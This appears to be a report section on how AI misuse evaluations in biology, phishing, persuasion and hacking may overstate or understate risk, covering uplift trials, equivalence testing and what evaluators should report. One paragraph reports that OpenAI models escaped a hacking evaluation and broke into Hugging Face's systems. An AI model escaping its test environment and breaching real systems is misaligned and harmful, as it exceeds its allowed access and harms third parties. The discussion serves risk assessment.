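Experts write most benchmark questions, often in technical language that a novice wouldn't use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that people still treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model is to novices. Someone who can write such a question has already worked out what the problem is and can often tell when the answer is wrong, but a novice may not be able to do either.

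Good written work may not lead to good practical work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people using only the internet. But Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant effect on finishing the work. The gap between these results is suggestive, though Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

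Researchers also supply what an attacker or a campaign would have to find. Active Site stocked the laboratory, and most persuasion experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot. If only 0.9% of voters reply to a campaign's texts, multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of voters texted would overstate the conversations' total effect more than a hundredfold.

The simulated networks that Claude Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, but real defences might not have stopped it. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This wasn't misuse, since nobody had decided to attack the company, but the models did get past real defences. One break-in doesn't show how often such defences fail, which an assessor needs to know.

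Researchers running uplift trials also assume intent, because they tell participants what to attempt. Even a good sample of participants therefore can't show how many people will attempt misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that researchers studying misuse by terrorists also have to assume which of a terrorist's characteristics matter most in a sample.

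### Why tests understate risk

If a model refuses to answer during a test, the result may understate the risk from an attacker who can get around the refusals. Some of RAND's 2024 results had this problem. A test may also understate risk if participants make poor use of a model that does answer. In Active Site's trial, some people hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

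Benchmarks that score one answer per question could understate risk, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a real user can work with several models for hours, asking follow-up questions and improving a plan. They could also overstate it, since the novices in that study often did worse than the models did alone.

Test results go out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, one of whom observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Active Site gave its study participants GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, but only on day 28 of 39.

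Small trials can easily miss a real effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic that had only eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published a trial in which novices planned how to make a biological weapon, using either its own Beam model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Those problems leave it uncertain whether the models help, so the trial doesn't support that conclusion. Comparing two models also can't show how novices would do without either. Reflection does say that the trial covered a single threat and is only one piece of evidence, and it has begun laboratory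 trials for more capable models.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing before anyone claims a model is safe. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example, and want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it.

Active Site's trial was large enough to provide good evidence against a fivefold effect of mid-2025 models, though not against a doubling. The 95% interval for uplift on its main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

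### When both errors occur together

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained novices, while its own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. According to METR, nobody knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

Whether a test overstates or understates risk overall depends on how large the errors in each direction are, as well as how many there are. In the university phishing trial, small models wrote the AI emails. Suppose a better model would double the click rate, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure Heiding and colleagues took from marketing. Treating every click as a victim would overstate the number of victims by a factor of about 43, while using the weaker model would understate it by a factor of two. Together, these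 errors would make the estimate about 21 times too high.

Leaving out a stage distorts a comparison less than it distorts an estimate of absolute risk. If clicks on AI-written and human-written scam emails are equally likely to lead to a payment, the ratio of clicks is also the ratio of victims. The comparison is inaccurate if the model changes the chance of success at the missing stage, or if the people it helps at one stage are more likely than others to fail at the next.

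Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a design that could test for the second problem. They would divide a laboratory procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers could then see whether the people a model helped through an early segment do worse in later ones.

### How the domains differ

In hacking, fraud and persuasion, the model's output can be the attack itself, so researchers can test real emails, exploits or arguments. In biology, someone still has to turn a correct answer into laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far mainly affects digital tasks. This could change as laboratories automate more of their work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts written by an OpenAI model.

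The same success rate can also mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed. A criminal who sends 1,000 phishing emails gets 50 victims, each of whom loses a limited amount. Ten attempts to start an epidemic would have a 40% chance of at least one success, which could kill far more people than all recorded biological attacks combined. In most elections, a few hundred votes won by a chatbot would not change the result.

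Researchers can correct their estimates when harms are frequent. Attackers begin using some software flaws within days, and the FBI publishes fraud losses every year, although neither source isolates the effect of AI. Election results come even sooner, but ballots are secret, so researchers can't check which votes a chatbot changed. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, an epidemic started by a lone attacker would happen only about once in 670 years. Assessors of biological risk therefore have to rely heavily on tests, even though those tests leave out some of the most important stages.

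### Whether to wait for evidence on the whole chain

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed two concerns: that chatbots could help people plan biological attacks, and that specialized AI tools could help design harmful biological material. They found four studies of chatbots. Three compared the model with the internet, and none of those three clearly showed a significant effect. They also knew of no experiment on how better information affects the later stages of an attack.

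They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns, and described harm as a future risk rather than an immediate threat. But they called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk, and asked researchers to analyse the whole chain leading to harm, including skills, materials and laboratories.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) disputes this. It uses Sandberg and Nelson's model to argue that AI can raise the risk by making several steps easier, even if it can't complete the chain alone. According to the paper, ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could help with four of seven steps. Doubling the chance of success at each of those four would raise the overall chance 16-fold, but improving each by 5% would raise it by only 22%. The risk could therefore rise, but we can't tell whether the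 increase would be large without estimating how much easier each step becomes, which is a reason to do the analysis that Peppin and colleagues ask for.

A harder objection is that the evidence may come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting could leave society unprepared.

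Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. They note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. They also compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show whether a particular study is right.

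The two sides overlap, since Casper also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* with Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote an article on evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticize.

Active Site's trial result somewhat supports Peppin and colleagues. But the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a reason not to apply a reassuring conclusion about 2024 models to current ones.

Analysts can assess the whole chain without measuring every stage. In 2025, Righetti estimated every stage of his scenario, although he had good data for only a few. Nobody can safely measure the final stages of an epidemic attack in advance, so requiring such measurements would prevent any action until an attack had happened. It is more reasonable to require an explicit estimate, and stronger evidence when a measure is costly or hard to reverse. Many of the measures that Casper and colleagues favour would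 help governments gather evidence, so they need less justification than a ban would. METR similarly suggests that researchers spend less time proving that today's AI is safe and more time working out how to tell whether future AI is dangerous.

### Experts or novices

Active Site's trial and the Los Alamos pilot both tested novices. Some people who work on biological risk think uplift to experts matters more. Experts know what to ask and can recognize wrong answers, so they will probably benefit from a new ability first. If so, a developer that waits for novices to improve will notice the risk late. The scientist in charge of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, the suspect in the anthrax letters case and the people in Anthropic's five cases were all trained.

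The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti's figures for biology PhDs and science graduates illustrate the trade-off between a group's size and the risk from each member, although the graduates are not complete novices. He counts about 133 science graduates for every biology PhD. Without AI, his estimates imply that each PhD is about 400 times as likely as each graduate to attempt an attack and succeed, so PhDs pose more risk as a group. In his AI scenario, that ratio falls to about 37, and the graduates' greater numbers make them the riskier group.

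The comparison assumes that both groups would cause equally severe epidemics. Chan and colleagues think states and other well-resourced groups may gain relatively less from AI because they can already do more. But a small improvement could matter more when a group also has specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that included only novices and leading specialists could miss the group that gains most.

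Experts are harder to study because their skills differ so much. Researchers can account for this by having each person do one task with a model and a similar one without it, then comparing that person's two results. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten of their novices. The main difficulty with experts would be finding pairs of tasks that are equally difficult for people with different specialties.

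Until such trials exist, the case for focusing on experts rests mostly on history and plausibility. It is strongest as an argument about early warning. Trials with novices and graduates are still needed to find out when the number of capable people is about to grow.

### Six items for evaluators to report

CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an attacker's skills and resources to a ladder that AI can extend. Because attackers start with different skills and resources, the same model can make a large difference to one and none to another. The post lists six things a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure.

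| Item | Where the nine cases supply it |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and the threshold for it | Righetti and SaferAI define theirs. The phishing trials stop at a click |
| The actor, and what that actor already has | The laboratory trial, Righetti and SaferAI describe this well. Misuse reports often omit people's earlier skills |
| The bottleneck that the model weakens | Google DeepMind estimated the cost of each stage of a cyberattack. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial separated bad designs from failures at the bench |
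| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise | The university phishing trial compared time and clicks. Misuse reports usually lack a comparison without AI |
| The human work and physical limits that remain | The laboratory trial lists what it left out. Anthropic's espionage report describes the decisions people still made |
| Whether the same ability could help defenders | The Mythos figures cover this best, and one phishing study tested AI as a filter. The other cases say little about it |

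Righetti and SaferAI cover most of the items, but largely through estimates. The laboratory trial has better measurements of fewer items. Its tasks were deliberately harmless, so it couldn't measure how close anyone came to causing harm.

The cases most often leave out the sixth item, and omitting it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A test that measured only the attack would have missed this benefit.

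The list also omits how many people are likely to try. An evaluator could report all six items without showing whether people attempt the attack once a century or thousands of times a day.
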